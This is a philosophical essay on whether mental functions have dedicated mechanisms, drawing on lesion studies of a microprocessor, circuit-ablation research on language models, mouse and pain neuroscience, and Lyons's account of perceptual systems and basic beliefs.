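Bergeron and Carruthers both allow a part to have many uses, but Bergeron's defence of specialisation also needs a single working that covers them. The danger is that a theorist can always find such a working by describing the part abstractly enough. Speaking, playing music, handling objects and making tea all involve doing things in order, but so does nearly everything else a person does. The description even fits the device's parts, since L makes its calls in order, A may add digits from right to left, and T may take a reading before it displays one. If "sequencing" described half of Anderson's 998 regions, learning that a region does sequencing would distinguish it only from the other half.

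Anderson and Penner-Wilger searched a database for experiments in which part of the left precentral gyrus, a region behind Broca's area, was active. They found 80 tasks, from fields as different as mathematics, emotion and the control of movement. They then looked for something that all the tasks might need and suggested, among other things, ordered storage. This is a sensible way to generate a hypothesis, but 80 varied tasks are bound to share some abstract requirement, and one is especially easy to find if researchers choose it after seeing the list.

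In the n-back task, which is also on their list, people see a series of items and have to say when the current one matches the item a certain number of steps earlier. Anderson and Penner-Wilger classify this as an order task. But Bergeron cites n-back experiments as evidence that a different region, the upper of the two frontal areas in Petrides's model, keeps track of items in working memory. The task requires people to keep track of both the items and their order, so activity in either region fits either description. Both regions may be doing what researchers claim, but we can't determine from n-back results alone which region does which job.

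Petrides's model is still a better example of how to describe a working than the proposals about Broca's area, because it gives two neighbouring areas different operations. The lower area should be active when people actively retrieve something from memory, and the upper one when they monitor several items. According to Bergeron, experiments with words, locations and other material have confirmed both predictions by comparing tasks that need the operation with otherwise similar tasks that don't. If the description had been as vague as "uses memory", we would have expected activity in both areas every time.

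These experiments show that an area is active when a task needs its supposed working. To show that the area is specialised, researchers must also show that it is active only when it performs that working. Suppose that an area is active in all 50 tasks that require retrieval, but also in 25 of 50 tasks that do not. It would pass the first test, but a third of the tasks that activate it would not involve retrieval. A theorist who responded by redescribing those 25 tasks as subtle cases of retrieval would be protecting the hypothesis from the evidence.

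Coltheart objects that neuroscientists can't yet say precisely what individual brain areas compute, so scans can't help us choose between theories of the mind. Bergeron replies that researchers can study corresponding areas in other animals. Petrides and his colleagues found a counterpart of Broca's area in macaque monkeys in 2005, and recordings from its cells may show in detail what it does. Areas that evolved from the same ancestral area probably work in similar ways, even if their uses have changed. But it isn't clear whether the macaque area corresponds to the language zone of Broca's area, its general-purpose zones or both. Studying what the human and macaque areas have in common may also miss whatever changed when people acquired language.

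A more direct test of sequencing would keep the material the same and change only whether its order matters. People could hear the same notes, or watch the same hand movements, and remember either which ones occurred or their order, with the two tasks equally difficult. If the language zone does sequencing for every kind of material, it should respond more when order matters in music and actions as well as in sentences. If it does so only for sentences, "sequencing" is the wrong description of what it does. If the surrounding general-purpose zones also respond more when order matters, the description may be true of the language zone but doesn't explain what is special about it.

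## What experiments show in systems whose parts are all known

Neuroscientists rarely know whether an experiment has identified the right parts of a brain, because nobody has a complete list of parts to check the result against. Engineers have such lists for computer chips, and researchers can alter any part of an artificial neural network. We can therefore use both to test whether the usual experiments find the right components.

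### A processor running three games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and engineers understand how it works at every level. Its arithmetic unit contains adders, the adders contain logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording studied three games as the chip's "behaviours": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

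To imitate brain damage, researchers forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published figures add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Jonas and Kording point out that no transistor is specialised for a video game. Each one helps to carry out a simple function, such as adding, that any game might use. Even so, a transistor looks like a "Donkey Kong transistor" if disabling it stops only that game, and it forms a perfect double dissociation with a transistor that, when disabled, stops only Space Invaders.

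An invented example shows how one transistor in an adder could seem to serve only one game. Binary numbers have columns for 1s, 2s, 4s, 8s, 16s and so on. Suppose the transistor is needed only to carry from the 8s column to the 16s. Space Invaders and Pitfall might add only small numbers while starting up, such as 3 and 4, and never need that carry. If Donkey Kong has to add 9 and 8 without that transistor, it will get 1 instead of 17 and may crash. A fourth game that added 12 and 5 would make the same error.

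The Donkey Kong transistors are therefore a gerrymandered collection. They share only the property of mattering to one of three games and not to the other two, and testing a fourth game could change which transistors are in the collection. The collection also fails Lyons's isolability condition for running Donkey Kong, because the game also needs the 1,560 transistors that all three games need. Lyons's idea of a virtual machine fits this case better. The system that runs Donkey Kong would consist of the game's program and the chip operations it uses, and the system that runs Pitfall would use many of the same transistors. The only part specific to Donkey Kong is its program, which is stored outside the processor.

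Recording the chip's activity was also misleading. Jonas and Kording show five transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel, although none is directly related to brightness. Another analysis tested whether activity in one area helps predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers, which store numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

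These failures don't show that the same methods would do as badly in brains. Patients' injuries are far larger than damage to a single transistor, and Jonas and Kording accept that disabling something like the whole graphics chip might roughly separate one function from another. They object that locating a function is only a first step towards understanding the processor. That is fair, but locating it is enough for someone who wants to know which part draws the pictures.

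The choice of tasks also made the experiment harder to interpret, because each game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. The test was also rather coarse. A transistor stuck on may disturb its neighbours in ways that a missing one would not, and the test counted a transistor as having no effect if a game needed it only after the first frame. The study does establish that a clean pattern of damage can suggest the wrong components even when the experimenter has complete access to the system.

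### Circuits and ablation in artificial networks

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. Many of its components are *attention heads*, which move information from one position in the text to another. Others are blocks of simple units that process the information at each position. A *circuit* is a small subset of these components and their connections that can reproduce most of the full model's performance on a task.

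Researchers look for circuits by *ablation*, removing the contribution of a component or connection and seeing what changes. They can replace the missing signal with zero, its average value, or the signal that the same component produces for a corrupted input that lacks the information the task requires. Ablating everything outside a circuit is the closest researchers have to a direct test of isolability.

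In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ablation to test the common assumption that circuits with different structures are different mechanisms. In their main task, copying, the model has to predict D after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". Each prompt contained five random words, the word to be copied, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The task was the same in all five conditions. Four conditions each used words from a different frequency band, based on how common the words were in the models' training text, and the fifth mixed words from all four bands.

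The researchers studied five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns). Their search procedure removed a connection whenever doing so changed the model's output by less than a set amount, and the connections that remained formed a circuit. They ran three searches for each condition in each model, which produced 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit recovered at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy. When they disabled a circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell below 0.5 per cent in all five models.

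The circuits differed considerably. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap was small in all five models (0.013 to 0.032) but statistically reliable. Someone who compared only the circuits' structures might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

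Three further tests count against that conclusion.

- Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that all five conditions shared, and added those found in only one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points for the condition the added connections came from, and by 73.3 points for the others. Across the five models, the benefit to other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent as large as the benefit to the original one. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by less than 3 points.
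- The full circuits were more accurate than the connections that all five conditions shared. In the four larger models, including every connection found in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of this gap.
- They also replaced a model's internal state at the end of one prompt with its state from a prompt that had a different answer. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94 per cent of the time. It made almost no difference whether the two prompts used equally common words.

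Whole circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with the rarer words were 92.1 per cent accurate on the more common words, but circuits found with the more common words were only 71.7 per cent accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the common-word circuits. The smaller circuits may be less complete versions of the same mechanism. The asymmetry probably isn't a general effect of rarity, because it reversed in four of the five models on subject-verb agreement. Connections found in only one condition transferred well in that task too.

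### One multiplier with a spare wire

A small change to the device with an adder A and a loop L shows how one mechanism can yield several circuits. Suppose that two wires carry sums from A back to L, and that either wire is enough. A search that tests wire 1 first will remove it, because L still receives its sums through wire 2, and must then keep wire 2. Testing wire 2 first leaves wire 1 instead. Both resulting circuits are minimal, although the device has only one multiplier. They share A and L but have different wires, so they have two of their four distinct parts in common, an overlap of 0.5.

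Bayat Makou and colleagues explain their results similarly. When several connections can perform the same function, small differences in the input determine which ones the search keeps. This would also explain why 87 to 93 per cent of the connections found in only one condition appeared in only one of the three searches run for that condition.

The transfer tests help us decide whether a system is unitary. If a model had one system for copying rare words and another for copying common words, "copying words" would describe a sum of two systems, much as "adds or reads temperature" does. We would then expect connections from one system to be of little use for the other system's words, but the connections tested helped with both kinds of words.

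These tests don't rule out several complete pathways that can each copy every word. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave this question open and say that researchers would need to ablate several circuits to answer it. Their results do narrow the possibilities, because a complete pathway that shared no connections with a circuit should have kept copying after they ablated that circuit. Any alternative pathway must therefore lie partly or entirely inside the circuit. If all the pathways share essential connections, the copying system is unitary, like the multiplier with a spare wire, but a circuit that contains two complete pathways with no connections in common is two systems.

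### A network with two real routes

Transfer tests are useful only if they can find separate mechanisms. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small networks on a task with two rules. When a prompt began with one cue, the network had to find an earlier occurrence of an item and copy what followed it. When it began with the other cue, the network had to look up the item in a table memorised during training and ignore the rest of the prompt.

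Seven networks learned both rules. In six, ablating the attention heads in the last three of four layers impaired copying but spared the memorised answers, while ablating the blocks of simple units in the same layers did the reverse. This double dissociation gave the researchers evidence of two routes before they looked for circuits.

Circuits found in different searches for the same rule overlapped by an average of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by an average of 0.211, and a circuit for one rule was only 57.7 per cent accurate on the other. Guessing would have been 50 per cent accurate, since each test was a choice between the two rules' answers. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

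By the unitariness condition, each of these networks has two systems, and "copies an item or looks it up" is a disjunctive task. The two systems might still share some parts, since their overlap was greater than the 0.141 expected from circuit size alone.

The control shows that the tests can detect separate routes in small networks trained on a task designed to need two of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that the tests might still miss two competing mechanisms in a large model trained on ordinary text.

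### What to put in place of the missing parts

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits are isolable by replacing every signal from outside the circuit. Setting these signals to zero, which seems to be the most literal test, reduced the circuits' accuracy almost to chance in the three largest Pythia models. With average signals instead, accuracy ranged from 14 to 68 per cent across the five models. With signals from corrupted prompts, accuracy averaged 88 to 96 per cent in the four larger models.

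The same circuit can therefore seem isolable or not, depending on what replaces the signals from the rest of the network. Replacing those signals with zeros is probably too severe, because it also removes any steady background signal that the circuit needs. Signals from corrupted prompts keep the background close to normal, but they may also carry general information that helps with the task. An average signal is a reasonable compromise, because it doesn't vary between prompts and so can't supply the answer to a particular one. With average signals in place, the circuits do only part of the copying alone.

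It also matters whether the substrate consists of components or of connections. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including connections that the search rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the connections that all five conditions shared, accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. A few attention heads may therefore be enough for a task only if they keep connections outside the proposed circuit.

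### How many experiments a claim needs

Even researchers who can access every part of a network can run only a finite number of experiments. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a general result about what those experiments can establish for claims that some quantity is above a threshold, such as "swapping these two components changes the answer more than 90 per cent of the time". A *certificate* is a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to assert such a claim. If the claim is false, the rule must have at most a fixed probability α of asserting it, however long the experiment runs.

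The result depends on the *information distance* D*, which measures how well the available experiments can distinguish the real mechanism from the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false. In symbols,

D* = max over *w* of inf over θ′ of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ ‖ P′ₐ).

Here θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false, and wₐ is the proportion of trials spent on experiment *a*. Pₐ and P′ₐ are the probabilities of that experiment's outcomes under the real mechanism and under θ′. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence per trial for Pₐ over P′ₐ.

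If D* is zero, even an unlimited number of trials can't certify the claim. If D* is positive, a certificate that is sure to eventually succeed needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average. He and colleagues also prove that an experiment can approach this minimum as α approaches zero, even if researchers know nothing about the mechanism in advance.

We can apply this to the claim about two components, with an error rate of 5 per cent. If swapping them changes the answer 95 per cent of the time, the information distance from the 90 per cent threshold is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10), or about 0.0167. The minimum number of trials is ln(20)/0.0167, or about 180. If the true rate is 91 per cent, the distance is only about 0.00057, and the minimum rises to roughly 5,200. Close to the threshold, halving the gap between the true rate and 90 per cent makes the minimum about four times as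 large.

The information distance also depends on what researchers can observe. If we can record only outputs, D* is zero for any claim about whether a calculator multiplies using a stored table or repeated addition. He and colleagues built two networks that pose the same problem. In one, each of four units receives signals from the other three, while in the other, signals pass along a chain. Both networks respond identically to the input after two steps. But recording a single internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials.

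### Same accuracy, different numbers of parts

He and colleagues also measured the smallest set of components that carries the answer to a task. They ran a network on two inputs with different answers, copied the activity of a few components from one run into the other, and checked whether the output switched. They trained 30 small networks to classify sequences as having an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 did so perfectly. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

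They then tested seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before the main experiments, they registered claims that a set of attention heads no larger than a given size was enough, and predicted how many trials each claim would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each, and 89 per cent of the trial counts fell within the predicted range. Showing that no smaller set is enough takes more trials, because researchers have to rule out each one. Ruling out all the pairs of heads in one model took between about 100,000 and 330,000 trials.

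The guarantee covers only a precisely stated claim. Researchers must first choose a task, a population of inputs, a set of possible interventions and a threshold, and they must draw the test inputs at random from that population. The threshold can affect how many parts a system seems to have. He and colleagues compared five models with the same design but different random starting values for training. The best pair of heads switched the answer 97.5 per cent of the time in one model and 90.5 per cent in another. Both models need two heads at a threshold of 90 per cent, but the second needs three at 95 per cent.

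A more serious limitation is that a component may carry an answer without having computed it. If we stop the device just before it reports that 3 × 4 is 12, and replace the total stored in L with the 10 from a run of 5 × 2, the device will report 10. The same swap works for any pair of problems, so a certificate could correctly state that one component is enough to carry the product, even though L can't multiply without A. Similarly, He and colleagues swapped the output of attention heads only at the last position in the prompt, so earlier components may have done much of the computation. Their method can establish with great confidence which parts carry an answer, but that is not enough to identify a cognitive system in Lyons's sense.

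### Silencing one half of the brain or both

Experiments that alter one part at a time can miss parts that back each other up. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe how Li and colleagues (2016) dealt with this problem in mice. Their experiment concerned the anterior lateral motor cortex, an area in each half of the brain that helps mice plan movements. In such experiments, a mouse learns which way to move but has to wait before moving. During the delay, activity in both halves of the brain predicts what the mouse will do. According to *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior*, silencing the area on one side during the delay makes mice more likely to choose that side.

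That effect shows that the area matters, but not how its two halves are related. Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half in some trials and both in others, and recorded the activity afterwards. The table compares their results with what we would expect from three simple arrangements.

| Arrangement | After silencing one half | After silencing both |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate copies of the plan, with no connection | The silenced half does not recover | Neither half recovers |
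| Two halves that each need the other to maintain the plan | Both halves lose the plan | Neither half recovers |
| Two copies, either of which can restore the other | The silenced half recovers | Neither half recovers |
| Observed | The silenced half recovered quickly | Activity had not recovered by the end of the delay |

The first two arrangements predict the wrong result when only one half is silenced. That result alone doesn't show whether the plan came back from the other half or from somewhere else in the brain. When both halves were silenced, nothing else restored the activity in time, so a source elsewhere in the brain is much less likely. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two halves are partly redundant, because either can maintain the plan, and coupled, because one can restore it in the other.

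Each half therefore seems isolable from the other with respect to maintaining the plan. The pair fails the unitariness condition because we can divide it into two parts that can each maintain the plan. The halves are probably best described as two systems of the same kind, as with duplicated detectors of repetition, even though the halves constantly influence each other. The experiment doesn't show that either half could maintain the plan without the rest of the brain, which remained active throughout.

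Hu and colleagues also describe evidence that the timing of an intervention matters. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region the birds recover their song. The sudden loss apparently disturbs other regions that can work without the silenced one once they have adjusted. In language models, later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head within a single run. The size of an intervention's effect may therefore overstate or understate what a part contributes.

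Altering parts in combination helps with the second problem. In the device with two wires between A and L, cutting one wire changes nothing, but cutting both stops the multiplication. However, the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts altered at once. The processor that Jonas and Kording studied has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors and 7.2 billion groups of three. In the mouse, the brain's symmetry suggests an obvious pair to test. In most other systems, researchers need a hypothesis about which parts back each other up before they can design the experiment.

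## A disputed case: whether pain has a mechanism of its own

Li and colleagues settled on a task, keeping a planned movement in mind, before they silenced parts of a mouse's brain. Philosophers who ask whether pain has its own mechanism have not agreed on a task. Someone who burns a finger feels a sting in a particular place, dislikes it, wants to pull the hand away and may start to worry about the injury. If "pain" means all of this, much of the brain probably helps to produce it, but if it means only the sting, a much smaller system might be enough.

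### Corns's argument against a single mechanism

The philosopher Jennifer Corns (2012), in *Pain Is Not a Natural Kind*, argues that no single mechanism underlies pain. By a natural kind she means a kind that is useful in scientific generalisations. She adapts a view from Richard Boyd, on which the best sign of such a kind is a cluster of properties that usually occur together because of an underlying mechanism. Boyd's main example is a biological species, whose members share many features because of their genes and environment.

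A typical pain includes a sensation, a perception, an emotion, thoughts and a motive to act. Corns uses clinical observations to argue that pain is not simply any one of these. She then examines the main scientific models, such as Ronald Melzack and Patrick Wall's theory that a "gate" in the spinal cord controls which signals from an injury reach the brain. The models allow for pain's many components, but she thinks none identifies a mechanism that explains why these components usually occur together. Researchers have also tried to sort pains into types, each with its own mechanism. Corns thinks this fails too, because each individual pain results from a different combination of mechanisms.

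In *The Complex Reality of Pain* (2020), Corns adds that pain is not an appropriate target for medical treatment, for the same reason. But she does not deny that people are in pain. In *Pain eliminativism* (2016), she argues that scientists could stop using the notion of pain without anyone having to give it up in everyday life, just as botanists can do without the notion of a weed, which gardeners need.

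Her argument depends partly on how closely the properties in a cluster have to be connected. If they must depend causally on one another, pain fails the test, because its properties too often occur without one another. If they need only be causally relevant to one another, the mechanism will include the whole brain, and perhaps the whole central nervous system.

Lyons's isolability condition falls between these two, since a pain system could be isolable without including a region that merely keeps a person awake. Pain in the broad sense would still lack a mechanism of its own, because it includes emotion and thought, which involve much of the brain's computing. But an activity without its own mechanism may still include a task that has one, as driving includes seeing the road.

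### Pain that persists despite knowledge

Casser and Clarke, in *Is pain modular?* (2023), consider the narrower task of determining from sensory signals whether, and in what way, something is painful. They argue that this processing makes inferences and that it is encapsulated, meaning it cannot use what the person believes.

The argument for inference relies on a comparison with vision. A retinal image is compatible with many scenes, so the visual system has to combine it with stored information about what scenes are usually like. Signals from an injury may be ambiguous too, because many of the nerve endings involved respond to heat, pressure and chemicals alike. Casser and Clarke also cite mirror therapy. People who have lost a limb sometimes feel pain in the missing part, and some report relief when a mirror makes their remaining limb appear in its place. Casser and Clarke suggest that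 the pain system treats the sight of an intact limb as evidence against damage and revises its estimate.

Their main evidence for encapsulation is the *thermal grill illusion*. A person touches alternating warm and cool bars. None of the bars hurts by itself, but together they produce a painful burning sensation if their temperatures differ by about 20°C or more. The burning continues even when the person knows the bars are harmless. Ordinary pains behave similarly. A papercut stings even when it looks trivial, and a tension headache doesn't stop when a doctor explains that a tight neck muscle is causing it.

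Casser and Clarke reject two other explanations of these cases. The first is that beliefs reach the pain system too slowly to affect it. But pain often starts minutes after an injury, and even the thermal grill usually takes several seconds to hurt. The second is that the pain system has access to beliefs but usually ignores them. Casser and Clarke think this is only a possibility until someone finds positive evidence for it, so they treat encapsulation as the default hypothesis.

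Casser and Clarke start from an observation that is plausible but largely untested. They acknowledge that they know of no systematic study of whether beliefs affect the thermal grill illusion, and they rely on a personal communication from the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard. Their everyday examples depend on introspection. These examples show that knowledge rarely abolishes a pain, but people could easily fail to notice a belief making a pain slightly weaker.

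### Placebos and expectation

People often report less pain after a dummy treatment, or *placebo*. Expectation also seems to strengthen real drugs, since patients need less painkiller after an operation if they see someone give it than if a hidden pump delivers it. The philosophers Henry Shevlin and Phoebe Friesen argued in 2021 that some of these effects occur because beliefs change pain processing itself, which would count against encapsulation.

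Casser and Clarke reply that a belief could change the signals that enter the pain system, or the judgement a person makes about a pain afterwards, without changing the processing in between. Shevlin and Friesen had pointed out that expectation alters activity in the spinal cord, which seems too early to be judgement. Casser and Clarke agree, but they think processing in the spinal cord comes before any inference about pain. In support, they cite a study by Ferrè and colleagues, which found evidence that the thermal grill illusion arises in the cortex.

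The other evidence comes from an experiment by Katja Wiech and colleagues, in which people saw a cue and then had to say quickly whether a painful stimulus was strong or weak. The researchers used a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches the threshold for one answer. Expectation could change the evidence or give one answer a head start. If "strong" requires 10 units of evidence and the cue supplies 4 in advance, people need only 6 more, so they should often give that answer quickly and sometimes wrongly. Wiech and colleagues concluded that expectation mainly affected the decision rather than the sensory evidence. Casser and Clarke take the decision to be a judgement about a pain the person already feels. The model alone doesn't establish this, because a pain system that makes inferences might also start with an expectation.

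Some placebo effects need no inference. After several doses of morphine, a dummy injection can produce relief similar to morphine's, probably because the person's body has come to associate injections with relief.

Each of these explanations probably applies to some placebo effects, but together they make encapsulation hard to test. If early effects count as changes to the input and late ones as changes to the judgement, only effects on the processing in between could count against encapsulation, and nobody knows where that processing begins and ends. Casser and Clarke also allow that there may be two pain modules, one that estimates damage to the body and another that determines whether pain would be useful in the circumstances. Beliefs could then affect what one module passes to the other, so even an effect on this intermediate processing might be compatible with encapsulation.

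### Pain without inference

Casser has since rejected the claim that pain processing makes inferences, arguing in *Pain Without Inference* (2025) that the error in the thermal grill illusion may come from touch. If people rest their index and ring fingers on warm surfaces and their middle finger on a neutral one, the neutral surface feels warm too. The touch system evidently combines temperatures from neighbouring places. It might therefore overestimate the heat of the grill, and the pain system would simply respond to that estimate.

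He also doubts the evidence from mirror therapy, since several larger trials found no significant relief. When relief occurs, it may come from a change in the limb's apparent position. People often feel a missing hand clenching painfully, and the mirror can make it seem to relax.

Pain also does not seem to resolve the ambiguities that inference was supposed to explain. People generally cannot tell pain caused by heat from pain caused by pressure, even when experimenters ask them to try. In a study of emergency patients, 37 per cent had felt no pain at the time of injury, although many had been at home or at work, where immediate pain would have encouraged them to look after the wound. Casser concludes that pain processing converts and passes on information without interpreting it.

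If he is right, the first premise of the argument for encapsulation fails, because a system that makes no inferences does not need stored information to interpret its input. Such a system could still be a cognitive system in Lyons's sense, since the device's thermometer also makes no inferences and meets all three conditions.

### Feeling pain without minding it

Some people with brain damage seem to feel pain without being bothered by it, which is called *pain asymbolia*. They may smile or laugh when a doctor pricks them hard enough to draw blood, and some offer another part of the body for more. The philosopher Nikola Grahek thought they feel real pain without its usual unpleasantness. According to Aydede's review of *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, Grahek thought asymbolia was the only clear case of this kind. *When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that people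 born unable to feel pain are not another example, because they seem to feel no pain at all.

*Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) reviews the clinical evidence. The most careful study, by Marcelo Berthier and colleagues in 1988, found six patients who met strict criteria for pain asymbolia. All six had damage to the insula or the neighbouring parietal operculum, regions folded into the side of the brain. They barely reacted to pinpricks, pinches, harmful heat or heavy pressure, and did not react properly to threatened slaps and punches.

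Berthier and colleagues gave three of the patients electric shocks of increasing strength. The patients said the shocks became painful at 5.1 milliamps on average, compared with 3.9 for five healthy people. This difference of about 31 per cent was not significant, but the groups were tiny. The patients' endurance, the gap between the first painful shock and the first intolerable one, was over 600 per cent greater than the healthy people's. Taken at face value, these results suggest the patients could still detect pain but had largely stopped minding it.

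Griffith and Kind question whether the patients felt pain at all. One of Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel's patients was pricked on the hand and asked if it hurt. She said that it did, but that she didn't know what it was, and that perhaps her heart hurt. In a later series of ten patients, two remembered the painful stimulus but said they had not felt the pain. Two patients in another study repeatedly denied that pinpricks hurt. Many patients also had trouble understanding or producing speech, which makes their answers hard to interpret. Griffith and Kind conclude that asymbolia is a symptom that accompanies several disorders rather than a syndrome of its own.

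Duval and Klein (2025) argue that asymbolics do feel pain. In *Is pain asymbolia a deficit or a syndrome?*, Klein and Duval (2024) trace the disagreement about how to classify the condition to a split between German and French traditions. The classification matters because a specific deficit would be better evidence for a separable part of a pain system than a symptom of some wider disturbance would be. The conflicting reports are a good reason not to rely heavily on asymbolia, but they don't show that every patient lacked pain. The shock experiment is hard to explain if the patients felt nothing unusual as the current rose.

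### Applying the three conditions

Whether pain has its own mechanism depends first on which task we consider, and evolutionary purpose does little to help us choose one. In *The Function of Pain*, Casser finds no biological evidence that pain evolved to inform animals about damage. In *Expanding Evaluativism*, De Luca-Noronha and de Souza Campos (2025) doubt that pain has a single function, since it may prevent injuries as well as signal them. The narrow task that Casser and Clarke describe is the better candidate for a single system because its inputs and outputs are reasonably definite.

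A system specialised for that task would perform no other cognitive task. Encapsulation can't establish this, because a system that used none of a person's beliefs might still produce itches as well as pains. Casser and Clarke propose that pain systems have their own stores of information, but this is part of their hypothesis, not evidence for it. The regions damaged in asymbolia may well have wider uses. The patients ignored threatened punches as well as real pinpricks, and in monkeys some cells in these regions respond both to harmful stimuli and to things the animal sees. On the generous reading of specialisation, such regions could still contribute operations to a specialised pain system, but nobody has yet identified those operations.

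Whether the system is isolable depends on where the task begins. Suppose Casser is right that thermal grill pain results from a mistaken estimate of temperature. If the task begins with signals from the skin, the estimate is not an input, and the system works only if the estimate varies with those signals. The touch processing that produces the estimate is therefore part of the system. If the task begins with temperature estimates, the system need not include touch processing.

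The evidence that either version could work alone is thin. A papercut can keep hurting even when the person judges the pain to be out of proportion, but this does not show that the pain would occur if nothing else in the brain computed anything. Asymbolia may be more informative, because if the patients could still detect when a shock became painful, detecting it does not require the parts of the brain they had lost. But only three patients took that test, and most of each patient's brain still worked.

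Unitariness matters most for the relation between the sensation and its unpleasantness. One part might produce the sting, and another might act on the first part's output to make the sting unpleasant. Damage to the second part would then leave a sting that the patient doesn't mind. But the two parts would still form one system for unpleasant pain, just as the adder and the loop form one system for multiplication.

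To show that there were two systems instead, researchers would need evidence that an injury can produce its usual unpleasantness without the sensory part. Aydede reports that Grahek also discusses "painfulness without pain". Such a case would be relevant, but not enough if the unpleasantness had another source, as with a bad smell. In *Unpleasantness, Motivational Oomph, and Painfulness*, Corns (2014) argues that unpleasantness and the motive to act can each occur without the other, and that even together they do not make an experience painful. As with faces and objects, the two may still share parts.

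Casser and Clarke's two modules are a similar case. If one module estimates the damage and the other uses that estimate to determine whether pain would be useful, neither can produce pain from sensory signals by itself. The two modules could therefore together form one cognitive system.

### No mechanism, several, or one with separable parts

When Corns denies that pain has a mechanism, she means that no one mechanism, or small set of mechanisms, explains pains in general. Pains still have causes on her view. In Roige Mas's terms, each pain could be a chain of causes that draws on many stable systems, with no further system for pain. This is the most plausible view of pain in the broad sense, though it rests partly on researchers' failure to find a common mechanism, and they may yet find one.

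One mechanism with separable parts fits the evidence on the sting of a burn or cut somewhat better. It would explain why the sting persists when the person knows it is out of proportion, and why brain damage might remove the unpleasantness but leave the sensation. This conclusion is tentative because it relies on an informal observation about the thermal grill and a few patients whose reports conflict.

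There could also be several mechanisms, each sufficient for a different type of pain, such as burns, migraines and the pain that sometimes begins years after a stroke. This differs from one mechanism with several parts, because the mechanism for burns could work even if the one for migraines did not. Corns rejects this view as well as the single mechanism. These pains start in different ways, but that doesn't show they have separate mechanisms, since they may share their later stages. A double dissociation between the pain of burns and migraines, produced by drugs or injuries, would be better evidence.

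## What the criteria decide about perceptual knowledge

Lyons also uses cognitive systems to determine which beliefs can be justified without evidence from other beliefs. Philosophers call such beliefs *basic*. Someone who believes that it will rain today needs a reason, such as a forecast, but someone who looks at a table and believes that it is there doesn't seem to need one.

Many philosophers think that a conscious experience, such as the way the table looks, justifies the belief instead. Lyons rejects this in his book *Perception and Basic Beliefs* (2009) and in *Two dogmas of empirical justification* (2020). One of his arguments concerns perceptual learning. Two people may have identical experiences while looking at the same bird, but only the one who has learned to recognise the species is justified in believing that it is a sparrow. Their experiences can't explain this difference,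 so Lyons looks for the explanation in the systems that produce the beliefs.

### Perceptual systems and basic beliefs

For Lyons, a perceptual belief is the output of a perceptual system, which is a cognitive system that meets four further conditions.

1. Its first inputs come from the sense organs.
2. The person has no direct voluntary control over the inputs to any of its subsystems.
3. It is *inferentially opaque*, meaning that no conscious beliefs occur between its inputs and its output.
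4. It has a normal history, meaning that it results from a combination of learning and innate constraints.

A system that meets the last two conditions is *primal*, whether or not it is perceptual. A belief is basic if and only if a primal system produces it without basing it on other beliefs. Memory, introspection and intuitions about logic can therefore produce basic beliefs too. Lyons points out that the theory also gives a plausible account of how general or specific perceptual beliefs are. For most people, "there's a table" is basic, but "there's a piece of furniture" and "there's an 1851 Chippendale table" are not.

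### Norman the clairvoyant

Lyons is a reliabilist. The simplest form of *reliabilism* holds that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. A well-known objection comes from an example that Laurence BonJour published in 1980. In the detailed version in *Against Inferential Reliabilism* (Graham 2014), a random mutation gives a boy called Norman a process that detects signals from the American president and reliably produces true beliefs about where the president is. Norman doesn't know he has this process and has no other evidence about the president's location. Nearly everyone, including leading reliabilists, thinks his beliefs are unjustified, so reliability alone does not seem to be enough for justification.

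Lyons replies that reliability is enough only for basic beliefs. Any other belief has to come from a reliable inference that starts from justified beliefs. In both cases the justification is *prima facie*, so contrary evidence can defeat it. The process behind Norman's belief about the president is reliable and opaque, and it doesn't use his other beliefs. But it appeared suddenly, so it lacks the normal history a primal process needs. His belief is therefore not basic, and it is unjustified because no other belief supports it.

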